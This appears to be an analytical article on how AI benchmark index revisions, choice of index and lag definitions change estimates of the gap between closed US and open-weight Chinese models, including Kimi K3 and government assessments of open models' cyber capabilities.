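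The largest break in the series came with version 4.0, when the top score fell from 73 to 50, as the technology news site The Decoder reported. The score fell because Artificial Analysis had changed the weights and replaced three tests that leading models had nearly mastered with three harder ones, not because any model had become worse.

### The same models under successive versions

Artificial Analysis rescores leading models when the index version changes, so readers can use old announcements and new pages to compare the gap between the same two models under each version. The table makes this comparison between leading closed American models and leading open-weight Chinese ones. It skips from version 4.1.1 to 4.3 because 4.2 lasted only a few weeks.

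| Change of version | Closed model | Open model | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 to 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.8 (61.4 → 56) | MiniMax M3 (54.7 → 44) | 6.7 | 12 |
| 4.0 to 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.8 (61.4 → 56) | DeepSeek V4 Pro (51.5 → 44) | 9.9 | 12 |
| 4.1.1 to 4.3 | Claude Opus 5 (63 → 51) | GLM-5.3 (60 → 44) | 3 | 7 |
| 4.1.1 to 4.3 | Claude Opus 5 (63 → 51) | DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (53 → 36) | 10 | 15 |
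| 4.3 to 5.0.1 | Claude Opus 5 (51 → 44) | GLM-5.3 (44 → 32) | 7 | 12 |

The version 4.0 scores come from a copy of the leaderboard in MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026). For version 4.1.1, the GLM-5.3 score comes from Techmeme's *Z.ai's GLM-5.3 with max reasoning scores 60*, and the score for DeepSeek's August release comes from the programmer Simon Willison's blog (2026). The latest scores are in Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* and *GLM-5.3*.

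The gap widened in every row. Since the models are the same, the change comes entirely from the index and measurement error. The founders of Artificial Analysis aim for an error of at most one point either way on each score, and most of these scores are rounded. Error of that size could explain the 2.1-point increase in the second row, but it can hardly explain the increases in the other rows.

The change looks even larger as a percentage. Dividing the gap by the lower-scoring model's score, which is Stanford HAI's method, puts Claude Opus 5's lead over GLM-5.3 at 5 percent in August, 16 percent in September and 38 percent in November.

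Anyone who follows only the top of the leaderboard will confuse changes caused by a new version with real changes in the gap. In August, the best closed model led the best open models by 3 points, 63 to 60. In September, under version 4.3, the lead was 9 points, 53 to 44. Four of the six added points came from the new version. The other two came from newer American models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which had overtaken Claude Opus 5.

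#### Why the gaps widened

The tendency of harder tests to spread models out explains little of the change between versions 4.1.1 and 4.3. GPT-5.6 Luna, a small closed American model, fell from 52 to 38. A straight line through its scores and those of Claude Opus 5 predicts that a model with 60 points under the old version would get about 47 under the new one. The line fits Claude Fable 5, which went from 62 to 50. But GLM-5.3, which had 60, got 44, and DeepSeek's August release was also about 3 points below the line. So the new version lowered these open models' scores by more than the general spread predicts.

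One test, Terminal-Bench, accounts for much of the gap's growth, at least for Moonshot's Kimi K3, which tied with GLM-5.3 under both versions of the index. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Claude Opus 5 scored 89 percent, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), and Kimi K3 scored 85. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, they scored 49 and 12.6 percent (Artificial Analysis; Artificial Analysis, *Kimi K3*). The test's weight fell from 16 to 10 percent, but its contribution to the gap rose from 0.6 index points to 3.6, which explains three of the four points by which the gap between these two models grew.

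The gap between the two models also grew in log-odds, from 0.36 on the old test to 1.90 on the new one, so the small gap on the old test was not merely an effect of percentages near the ceiling. The harder tasks revealed a difference that no conversion of the old scores would have shown, as MMLU-Pro did for OpenAI's models. Artificial Analysis also changed the software through which models use the command line at the same time, which may account for some of the difference.

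Artificial Analysis lists Terminal-Bench 4.0 as public, so Kimi K3's result can't have been caused mainly by private tests exposing an open model that had trained on public ones.

The earlier change, from version 4.0 to 4.1, did not divide models by country either. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview fell from 57.2 to 46, about as far as the Chinese model MiniMax M3, so its lead over MiniMax only went from 2.5 points to 2. Version 4.1 gave more weight to agentic tasks, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models lost only about 5 points each. A comparison that used Google's model to represent the United States would therefore show almost no change in the gap with MiniMax.

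Version 5.0 replaced half of the index by weight, counting the harder successors of CritPt and Humanity's Last Exam as new tests. Without both models' scores on each new test, one can't tell how much each test contributed to the gap's last increase, from 7 points to 12. HLE-Diamond's image questions probably contributed, because Claude Opus 5 can process images and GLM-5.3 can't. This is a real limitation of GLM-5.3, but a reader interested in how well the two models reason would not want it to affect the gap.

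#### Version 3.0 to 4.0

For the largest break, the comparison is between three closed American models. The version 3.0 scores come from Aigazine and the version 4.0 scores from The Decoder:

| Model | Version 3.0 | Version 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 73 | 50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73 | 48 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70 | 49 |

In the new version, GPT-5.2's lead over Claude Opus 4.5 shrank from 3 points to 1, and Gemini 3 Pro went from 3 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 to 1 point behind. A one-point difference is within the margin of error, so the reversal may not be real. Even so, harder tests don't necessarily widen every gap.

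### Staying current or staying comparable

Artificial Analysis has good reasons to keep changing the tests. Micah Hill-Smith, one of its founders, told Latent Space that nearly every new model would saturate the first version of the index. He also said that developers work towards whatever everyone measures. For example, models became exceptional at competition mathematics, but only part of that skill carries over to coding agents. Hill-Smith thinks the only remedy is to keep building new tests.

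Artificial Analysis also "deliberately held back updates" during the summer of 2026 to keep the index stable while developers released major models. In September, it decided that frontier models were advancing too fast to wait any longer.

If Artificial Analysis had kept version 4.1.1, Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 would still be 3 points apart, and the index would not measure the harder work on which they differ. Because it changed the tests, the published scores can't show whether open models caught up or fell behind between January and November. Each version can be used to compare models at one date, but measuring a trend requires scores from a single version.

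Retesting every old model would restore the series, but it is expensive. Running Claude Opus 5 cost about $2 per task in July and almost $12 under version 5.0.1. Raschka (2026), an AI researcher who keeps an online gallery of model designs, matched 87 of his entries to Artificial Analysis' pages in early November and found version 5.0 totals for only 15. A formula cannot convert old scores into new ones either, because models with the same old score can get quite different new scores. DeepSeek's August release was one point ahead of GPT-5.6 Luna under version 4.1.1 and two points behind it under version 4.3.

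An easier solution would be to publish old and new scores side by side for a dozen leading models at every version change. Raschka does something like this by keeping the final version 4.3.2 scores next to the version 5.0 ones. Epoch AI's index avoids the break between versions, but refitting it changes old scores, as happened with o3.

### One number for buyers

Hill-Smith calls the index the "best single number to look at for how smart the models are", but says it doesn't tell the whole story. The website also shows the separate results. This is a reasonable service for a developer who needs a shortlist from dozens of models and can test the candidates afterwards.

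"How smart" may not be the right description of what the index measures. Its weights reflect a judgment about which work matters, and Hill-Smith says that successive versions moved closer to what developers care about. Aravind Sundar, a researcher whom VentureBeat quoted on version 4.0, thought that it measured intelligence "less by recall and more by economically useful action". An index built this way measures everyday usefulness at least as much as general capability. For example, 5 percent of the score is for not making answers up, and a program that answered "I don't know" to every question would get all 5 points. Any buyer would want this kind of honesty, but George Cameron, the other founder, says that it doesn't correlate strongly with intelligence.

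Artificial Analysis could reply that useful work is a better test of capability than exam questions are, and the results on Terminal-Bench 4.0 support that. But users need different things, so this doesn't determine how much weight each benchmark should get. If Terminal-Bench had kept its June weight of 16 percent in version 4.3, and the other weights had shrunk in proportion, Claude Opus 5 would have led Kimi K3 by about 9 points instead of 7.

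## Kimi K3 in July 2026: one model and many gaps

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and published the weights on July 27, the date that SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard* uses as the release date. With 2.8 trillion parameters, K3 was by far the largest open-weight model. Commentators' estimates of the remaining American lead ranged from zero to about eight months.

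Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* had the boldest headline and relied mainly on Arena's rankings. Its text claimed only that K3 had caught up with models that defined the American frontier "just weeks ago". Axios' launch-day report, *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), had warned that K3 had been available for only hours. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the gap at a couple of weeks.

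Others saw a longer lag. The newsletter Interconnects estimated three to five months, down from a debated six to nine. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, called the Axios headline wrong and put the lag at four months or more, with a median guess of six. The same post cites Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of about eight months for pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Moonshot said in its announcement that K3 still trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

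The test results varied just as much. Some of the results in the table come from Artificial Analysis (2026) and Epoch AI. The win counts come from *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, in which the blogger scaling01 (2026) tried to estimate a lag from the results.

| Measurement | Kimi K3 | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 57 (third) | Fable 5: 60 |
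| Arena, front-end coding | first | Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol behind |
| Arena, text | level with GPT-5.6 Sol | Opus 4.8 behind |
| AA-Briefcase, office projects | 1543 | Fable 5: 1574 |
| GDPval-AA v2, office tasks | 1668 | Fable 5: 1760 |
| Moonshot's 35 tests, against Opus 4.8 | 30 wins | |
| Moonshot's 35 tests, against GPT-5.6 Sol | 19 wins | |
| Moonshot's 35 tests, against Fable 5 | 12 wins | |
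| FrontierMath | behind GPT-5.2 Pro | GPT-5.2 Pro was seven months old |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, September scores | 157.3 | Fable 5: 162.5 |

K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 86 percent of the 35 tests that Moonshot chose, and Fable 5 on 34 percent. Anthropic released those two models only 12 days apart, so K3's win rate depends far more on which one it is compared with than their release dates suggest. The win rate also counts narrow and large wins equally.

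scaling01 sorted the 35 tests by type: 12 on vision, 12 on agentic tasks, eight on coding and three on knowledge and reasoning. None covered long documents, hacking or biology, and there was little serious mathematics. That omission helped K3. On FrontierMath it hadn't yet reached the level of a model from December 2025, while in web design it was ahead of everyone.

The test conditions may have helped K3 too. Moonshot ran it at its maximum reasoning effort. For DeepSWE, a coding test, Moonshot's model card says K3 used the company's own agent software, while most rivals' scores came from the test's official leaderboard. CAISI avoided this problem by giving every model the same agent software.

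### Looking back and looking forward

The published lags for DeepSeek V4 and for China as a whole were all backward-looking, meaning they measured the time since the leader was at the follower's present level. Analysts can calculate this from models that already exist. A forward-looking lag, which is the time until the follower reaches the leader's present level, requires a forecast.

Even the backward-looking lag needs some interpretation, because a follower rarely gets exactly the same score as an earlier leader. The nearest-model method finds the leader's models just below and just above the follower and reports the time since each came out. The trend-line method fits a line or curve to each side's releases and measures the horizontal distance between them, as CAISI did. scaling01 used both methods on two indices:

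| Index | Nearest models | Trend lines |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | 1.2 to 1.6 months | 2.9 months |
| Epoch-style, preliminary score | 4.4 to 5.3 months | 6.1 months |

The nearest-model figures are the ages of two models when K3 came out. K3 scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index, between Opus 4.8 at 56 and Fable 5 at 60. Opus 4.8 was then 49 days old (1.6 months), and Fable 5 was 37 days old (1.2 months).

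Such a range looks more precise than it is. A one-point error in both scores, which is within Artificial Analysis' own margin, could put K3 just below Opus 4.8. The range would then extend to an earlier model, probably GPT-5.5, which was 84 days old. A difference too small to notice in use would raise the upper end of the range from 1.6 months to 2.8.

Trend lines are steadier because they use many releases, and they show whether the gap is growing or shrinking. But they depend on the shape of the fitted curve, and they hide sudden breaks. Even if K3 had been a real leap for Chinese developers, one new point at the end of a long series would hardly have moved the line. scaling01 acknowledges that this could disadvantage K3, but doubts that a model less than twice the size of DeepSeek V4 would break the trend through size alone.

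The choice of index mattered more than the choice of method. Switching from nearest models to trend lines added a month or two to the gap, while switching from the Artificial Analysis index to the Epoch-style score added more than three months. The forecast curves for the two countries crossed in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but never crossed on the Epoch-style score.

Most of this difference probably comes from what the indices measure. In July, coding and agentic tasks, K3's strengths, made up 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis index. The preliminary Epoch-style score included FrontierMath, where K3 was weak. scaling01 prefers Epoch AI's method for measuring general capability, but neither lag is wrong. A company that wants a coding agent has good reason to care more about the shorter lag.

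### Epoch AI's later score

Epoch AI had not yet rated K3 when scaling01 began the analysis, so scaling01 first converted K3's Artificial Analysis score to Epoch AI's scale, using the close correlation between the two indices. This gave an estimate of 158.3. When Epoch AI published some early test results, scaling01 combined them with Moonshot's results to calculate a score directly. That score was 155.5, with a 90 percent interval from 153.9 to 158.2.

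Epoch AI's own score, in its data from September 1, is 157.3, with an interval from 154.7 to 159.7. This score should replace the preliminary figure because it draws on more results.

The nearest-model lag, however, is still 4.4 to 5.3 months, because it depends only on which two models K3 scores between. Those are still GPT-5.3 Codex, which OpenAI released on February 5 and which scores 156.2, and GPT-5.4 Pro, which came out on March 5 and scores 158.6. K3's preliminary score was almost level with the older model's, and its score is now about halfway between the two.

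The trend-line estimate does change. Epoch AI's line through the record-setting models reaches 157.3 around February 10, about 5.1 months before K3's release. This calculation differs slightly from scaling01's, which compared two lines instead of one model and one line. But the 6.1-month estimate relied on the lower score for K3, and I see no reason to prefer it now.

K3's margin of error matters more than any of this. At the bottom of its interval, K3 would score between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro, a lag of 7.1 to 7.9 months. At the top, it would score between GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro, a lag of 2.8 to 4.4 months. These ranges ignore the error in the American scores. The best single estimate is around five months, and a lag of a couple of weeks is hard to reconcile with the index.

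### How the two lags come apart

Suppose the leader is 10 points ahead and gained those points at a rate of 20 a year. The backward-looking lag is six months. If the follower gains only 10 points a year, it will need twelve months to reach the same level. In general,

backward-looking lag = gap in points / the leader's past pace,

forward-looking lag = gap in points / the follower's future pace.

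The backward-looking lag equals the time the follower will need to catch up only if the follower covers the distance as fast as the leader did. If the leader speeds up and the follower doesn't, the lag is shorter than the time the follower will need. If both speed up, a lag of the same number of months covers more progress than it used to. thezvi makes this point by writing that the gap is now fewer months but "the months are denser now".

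Jumps in the leader's score can make the two lags differ even more. A leader might stay at 100 points for a year and then release a model that scores 110. If the follower reaches 101 the next day, it is one day behind looking back, because the leader passed 101 only the day before. If the follower gains one point a month, it will take another nine months to reach 110.

K3 was a milder case. The table uses Epoch AI's September scores for the last four Chinese models that set a national record. The backward-looking lag is the time since the first better American model came out. The forward-looking lag is the time a Chinese developer would need to match the best American model available that day if it gained 13.8 points a year, which is scaling01's estimate of Moonshot's pace.

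| Chinese model | Release | Gap in points | Backward-looking | Forward-looking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | April 7 | 7.7 | 4.6 months | 6.7 months |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 20 | 7.6 | 5.0 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 19 | 8.2 | 5.2 | 7.1 |
| Kimi K3 | July 16 | 5.2 | 4.4 | 4.5 |

From Qwen3.7-Max to K3, the gap in points and the forward-looking lag each fell by more than a third, but the backward-looking lag fell by less than a month. The American record rose by 5.5 points between early February and late April, then by less than one point before K3 came out. Chinese developers narrowed the gap considerably during this slowdown, but the American models that K3 had to beat were also getting older.

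Axios was therefore responding to a real change, but the lead had not ended. thezvi reports that K3's preliminary score was exactly on the Chinese trend line, so K3 wasn't unusually early by the standard of previous Chinese releases.

The lag also depends on the day it is measured. On July 15, the best Chinese model on the index was still Qwen3.7-Max, and the first American model to beat it was seven months old. K3 cut the lag to 4.4 months overnight. By September 1, with no better Chinese model in the data, the lag had grown to 5.9 months. The table avoids this problem by comparing only lags measured on release days. Headline writers usually report the lag on release days too, but they tend to compare it with an average, such as Epoch AI's seven months.

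### Public release, internal use and Mythos Preview

The strongest American model in the spring of 2026 was probably Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched on April 7 for a limited group of organisations in its Glasswing program. Anthropic's employees had had access to a version since February 24. The public could use a model of similar strength from June 9, when Anthropic released Fable 5.

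scaling01 used Mythos Preview as the target for the forward-looking lag. Epoch AI had no score for it, so scaling01 converted one from Anthropic's own version of the index and got 161, with an interval from 158 to 166. The table shows when the trend lines reach 161. Like scaling01's figures, the third column counts from Mythos Preview's launch, while the last counts from K3's.

| Trend line | Reaches 161 | Months from April 7 | Months from July 16 |
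|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | December 23, 2026 | 8.6 | 5.3 |
| Z.ai | December 31, 2026 | 8.8 | 5.5 |
| All leading Chinese models | March 7, 2027 | 11.0 | 7.7 |

The published forecast of 8.6 to 11 months predicts how old Mythos Preview will be when a Chinese model matches it. It is easy to mistake for the time remaining as of July, which was 5.3 to 7.7 months under the same forecast. The predicted age is the lag at that future date, and it is about twice K3's lag, so the forecast implies that the gap will widen.

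The forecasts are rough. The 90 percent range for Z.ai runs from October 2026 to April 2027, and it leaves out uncertainty in the target by holding Mythos Preview's score fixed at 161. The forecasts also don't support the idea that K3 was ahead of schedule. Gordon (2026), in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*, wrote that analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Fable until early 2027. K3 was still 5 points short of Fable 5 on Epoch AI's index, so that expectation could yet prove right.

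#### What changes with the date

The forward figures depend a good deal on the starting date. If the best Chinese models reach 161 on March 7, 2027, they will match Mythos Preview 11 months after its launch, but more than 12 months after Anthropic's employees began using it. Counted from the public release of Fable 5, the gap would be about 9 months.

K3's backward-looking lag hardly depends on how Mythos Preview is counted. Leaving Mythos Preview out makes no difference, because GPT-5.4 Pro scored higher than K3 and was available to anyone a month before Mythos Preview launched. Counting Mythos Preview from February 24 would make the date on which an American company passed K3's level only nine days earlier, lengthening the lag from 4.4 months to 4.7.

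Mythos Preview has more influence on the trend lines. Anthropic's scores rise by 25 points a year with it and 18.1 without it. Including this one model, which has a converted score and an interval 8 points wide, therefore raises the leading company's estimated pace by more than a third. scaling01 found that Chinese models don't catch up in either case, but any forecast of how far behind they will be in a year depends heavily on Mythos Preview's estimated score.

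*It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, a forum post from before K3's release, shows how the two kinds of lag get mixed up. The post put the lag below two months because Kimi K2.6 had come out in April and scored higher on the Artificial Analysis index than Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. (The releases were 74 days apart.) A reply put the true gap at about six months, arguing that Anthropic already had Mythos internally in February. But the post was about how long ago an American company had a model as good as K2.6. Mythos was much stronger than K2.6, so its date can't settle that question.

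Using internal dates for one side only would also be unfair. Moonshot must have finished K3 before July 16, and OpenAI must have finished GPT-5.4 Pro before March 5, but outsiders don't know how long before. Only the difference between these delays affects the lag. scaling01 suggests that American companies' more thorough safety testing could add a month to the real lag, which is plausible but hard to check. Because K3 is an open-weight model, its release could also be counted from July 27, when people could download it, which adds 11 days.

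An index can't include unreleased models, because they have no scores. scaling01 thought in July that Anthropic and OpenAI were holding back their best models, and that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 had presumably finished training. If so, the lag between what the companies had built was longer than the lag between what they had released. Public release dates suit a buyer, who can only choose between models on sale. A government that wants to know what a company can already do needs internal completion dates, which it would have to get from the company.

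### Later releases

Two more Chinese companies came close to K3's level within a month. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max, released August 2, scored 156.4 on Epoch AI's index, and DeepSeek's August 13 version of V4 Pro scored 155.2. Their backward-looking lags on release were 4.9 and 6.2 months. These results make it unlikely that K3's score was a fluke or that only Moonshot had improved. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 eight days after K3, but it scored slightly below Fable 5 on Epoch's index, so the American record did not change. As of September 1, no Chinese model had come within five points of that record. K3's close result on the Artificial Analysis index lasted only until September, when harder tests replaced several old ones.

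Estimates of the gap in the autumn still ranged from two to four months. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, in Tom's Hardware, reported the four-month estimate from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. In October, Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University told China Daily that the gap had narrowed since DeepSeek's breakthrough to two or three months, or about one generation of models.

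Moonshot then launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of K3, on October 23. China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026) reports gains in coding, financial research and 3D design. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the model passed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index. Moonshot released the weights in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

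GPT-6 Astra had been one of the two best American models on that index in September, so K3.1 Pro's lag there was probably about two months or less. This is strong evidence that Chinese developers were keeping up on coding and office work, but weaker evidence about general capability, because K3's lag had been about a month and a half on the same index and about five months on Epoch AI's scores. Franzen's list of the models that K3.1 Pro overtook also includes none from Anthropic, which led the index in July.

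*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) reports that commentators were still arguing in late November over whether to measure the gap in weeks or months. Gul suggests that no single Chinese company may ever beat the top American ones at everything, but that several might each lead in one field, as ByteDance has with video. An index that compares each country's best all-round model would not reflect this, because it doesn't combine one Chinese company's strength in video with another's in coding.

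In the same week, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that chip controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers) could cause Chinese models to fall up to nine months behind. This is a forecast, so it can be true even if the current lag is two months.

Checking scaling01's forecast for December will take care because the index's scale has changed since July. In July, scaling01 listed Fable 5 at 160 and estimated Mythos Preview at 161. By September, Epoch AI had refitted the index with new results, and Fable 5 was at 162.5. A Chinese model that scores 161 on the newer scale would therefore still be behind Fable 5, and probably further behind Mythos Preview.

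## The gap in cyber capability between open and closed models

A general index averages over so many skills that it reveals little about any one danger. Governments worried about hacking want to know how soon after a closed model gains a dangerous ability anyone will be able to download a model with the same ability. The developer of a closed model can monitor its users, block requests or withdraw the model. Nobody can do any of this once a model's weights are public, and users can remove its safeguards. UK AISI, the British government's testing body, calls the interval between the closed model and its open equivalent a "preparation time", in which defenders can use the best closed models to fix weaknesses.

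### UK AISI's four to seven months

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) puts the lag at four to seven months. The lag was six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

The estimate is based on two Chinese models and two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 narrow tasks that each require a particular skill, and the models had five attempts at each task. The second uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack. One of these ranges, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

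| Model | Narrow tasks | The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | level with Claude Opus 4.6, 4 months older | level with Claude Opus 4.5, almost 7 months older |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | level with Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older | below Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |

The published range fits GLM-5.2 but not DeepSeek's V4. Sonnet 4.5 was behind the best closed models in hacking when it came out, so the frontier had passed V4's level on The Last Ones more than seven months before V4's release. Even on the narrow tasks, five months may underestimate V4's lag. In the newsletter *Import AI 465*, Clark places V4 between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which would make the lag five to eight and a half months.

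Of the 70 tasks, 43 are at the two easiest levels and only eight are at expert level, so the average could hide a gap on the hard tasks. AISI published a direct check of this, which few makers of AI indices do, and found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at all four levels. The closest closed models were also the same ones on the full suite of 96 tasks with 20 times the token limit.

The ranges provide weaker evidence, as AISI acknowledges, because there are fewer of them. Their results are also harder to interpret, since a model may stall because it lacks the skill for one step or because it can't carry out a long plan.

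Whether the gap narrowed depends on whether it is measured in months or in task length. In February 2026, UK AISI estimated that the length of cyber task that frontier models complete 80 percent of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that pace, a lag of six to ten months means the leading models can complete tasks 2.4 to 4.4 times as long as open models can, and a lag of four to seven months means 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. But in April, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen. GLM-5.2 was level with a February model, so its gap to July's leading models was larger than the average pace implies. AISI warns that its figure doesn't predict whether open models will repeat those jumps.

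It also warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) uses the word "cyber" in the article but not in the headline.

### A short lag and a large gap

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 in the same month and also found it similar in hacking to Opus 4.6, which is four months older. Two government bodies using different tests therefore agree on a four-month gap in hacking. Overall, CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2, which is six months older.

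In points, however, hacking was one of GLM-5.2's weakest areas:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| ExploitBench | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

GLM-5.2 trailed the best American model by 31 and 36 points on these hacking tests, compared with at most 8.5 on any science or mathematics test. The gap in points was large despite the short lag because the leading models had improved so much since February. GLM-5.2 therefore appears closer to the frontier in hacking than in general when the gap is measured in months, but further from it when the gap is measured in points.

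The table also shows that a narrower index still needs weights. If the two tests count equally, Mythos Preview leads GPT-5.5 by 61.4 to 55.6. If every task counts equally, the 285 challenges in CTF-Archive-Diamond outweigh the 41 in ExploitBench, and GPT-5.5 leads by 66.8 to 64.5.

Other testers didn't find a large gap. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found GLM-5.2 on par with leading American models at investigating incidents and discovering vulnerabilities. The results probably differ because finding a weakness and building a working attack on it are different abilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) argues that older models were already good at finding weaknesses, and that no unsaturated benchmark measured this ability in source code. ExploitBench measures how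 well models build attacks, and models still differ widely in that ability.

### Kimi K3: an average, a threshold and one success in ten

UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 a week after its release. The general indices had put K3 anywhere from one to six months behind. The hacking results look very different depending on what one wants to know:

| Question | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
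|---|---|---|
| How much of ExploitBench does it get through on average? | 32% | 76% |
| On how many of the 41 tasks does it reach the most severe outcome? | 0 | 20 on average |
| How far does it get in The Last Ones on average? | step 17 of 32 | step 28.5 |
| How often does it complete The Last Ones? | 1 in 10 | 6 or 7 in 10 for the best |

The 76 percent figure comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. TechInformed covered the same assessment but led with K3 completing a simulated network attack, and both headlines are accurate.

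ExploitBench's average score doesn't show how often a model gains the ability to run any code on the target, which is the most severe outcome and the one that matters most for safety. Each task has 16 markers of progress, and the score is the share of markers a model reaches. A model that reached five markers on every task would score 31 percent without ever gaining that ability. A model that reached all 16 on 13 tasks and none on the rest would score 32 percent and gain it 13 times. Giving ExploitBench more weight in an index can't fix this, because within the benchmark's own score, partial progress on many tasks can make up for never fully succeeding on any.

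K3 solved none of the 41 tasks, which suggests a low success rate but doesn't prove that it can't solve any of them. A model with a 7 percent chance of solving each task would still fail all 41 about one time in twenty.

The single success on The Last Ones is just as uncertain. One in ten is compatible with a true success rate of anything from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. If the rate is 10 percent and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

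1 − 0.9ⁿ,

or 65 percent for ten attempts. The best closed models, at 60 or 70 percent per attempt, would be almost certain to succeed at least once in ten. Their lead over K3 is 50 to 60 percentage points on a single attempt but about 35 points on the best of ten.

Which of these gaps matters depends on whether an attacker can keep trying. The Last Ones has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a best-of-ten score suits it better than it would suit a well-guarded network, where an attacker might not get another try after the first failure.

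The lag in months also depends on which result is measured. Mythos Preview, launched on April 7, was the first model to complete The Last Ones. K3, which also completed it, was released a little over three months later. K3 had not yet reached the most severe outcome on ExploitBench, so its lag on that measure could not yet be calculated.

Best-of-several results cause confusion when reports leave out the number of attempts. In October, AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, had completed 3 of 13 attack scenarios "at least once" in tests by the security firm Irregular. That is 23 percent of the scenarios, but it can't be compared with the 29.2 percent that Epoch AI lists for Mythos Preview on a benchmark by the same firm, because the Mythos Preview figure is the share of all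 runs that succeeded.

The Decoder suggests that K3 was stronger in general than in hacking because its training data lacked answers to advanced hacking requests. US officials accuse Moonshot of training K3 on the answers of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic's filters block such requests. The results fit this explanation, but they would fit equally well if Moonshot had simply put little effort into K3's hacking ability.

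### One benchmark or thirty-four

K3's rating on CAISI's cyber scale has a wide interval because it is based only on ExploitBench. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests UK AISI and CAISI could run.

A rough calculation shows how much one more test would have helped. In CAISI's one-parameter IRT model, the standard error of an ability estimate is about

1 / √(Σ p(1 − p)),

where the sum runs over the tasks and p is the chance of success on each. If one treats ExploitBench as 41 pass-or-fail tasks with a 32 percent chance on each, the 95 percent interval is about 114 Elo-type points either way. If K3 had also attempted the 285 tasks in CTF-Archive-Diamond and solved 40 percent, the interval would have shrunk to about 39 points. Neither interval would cover the possibility that K3 is unusually good or bad at the kind of work these tests contain.

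Epoch AI's cyber index draws on far more tests. It began in June with about fifteen, and the current version fits 34 cyber benchmarks together with those in the general index. A model needs results on at least two cyber tests to be rated, so ExploitBench alone would not have been enough to rate K3.

Using more tests makes the result depend less on any one of them, but the first version of the index had most of the problems of general indices. It counted UK AISI's narrow tasks as four benchmarks, one for each level of difficulty, so one institute's view of hacking was counted four times. Only one test was explicitly about defence. Epoch AI had to guess the highest achievable score on two other benchmarks because some of their tasks were faulty or possibly unsolvable, though changing the guess for one of them barely affected the results.

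The tests also define success differently. Most give the model a single attempt, but on OpenAI's simulated networks a model passes if any of 16 attempts succeeds. A model that succeeds one time in ten scores 10 percent under the first rule and 81 percent under the second. The fit can handle this as long as every model on a given test is scored by the same rule, because it estimates each test's difficulty separately. But the resulting "ability" mixes what a model does reliably with what it does occasionally, and safety decisions need to distinguish the two.

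In the spring, GPT-5.5 seemed about as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, partly because many of the tests they shared were nearly saturated and some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview. Harder tests then revealed a large difference. Epoch AI put Mythos Preview seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90 percent interval from three to 13 months. That ten-month range is wide for an index of fifteen tests, and wider than the lag people want to measure with it.

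A cyber index has a clearer purpose than a general index, so there is some basis for arguing about which tests belong in it. Its makers don't have to weigh hacking against mathematics, but they still have to decide how much weight to give finding vulnerabilities relative to exploiting them.

### GLM-5.3 and decisions about release

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14. It held back the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Within weeks, published accounts differed on whether the model was ahead of the American models, level with an earlier American model, or half a year behind.

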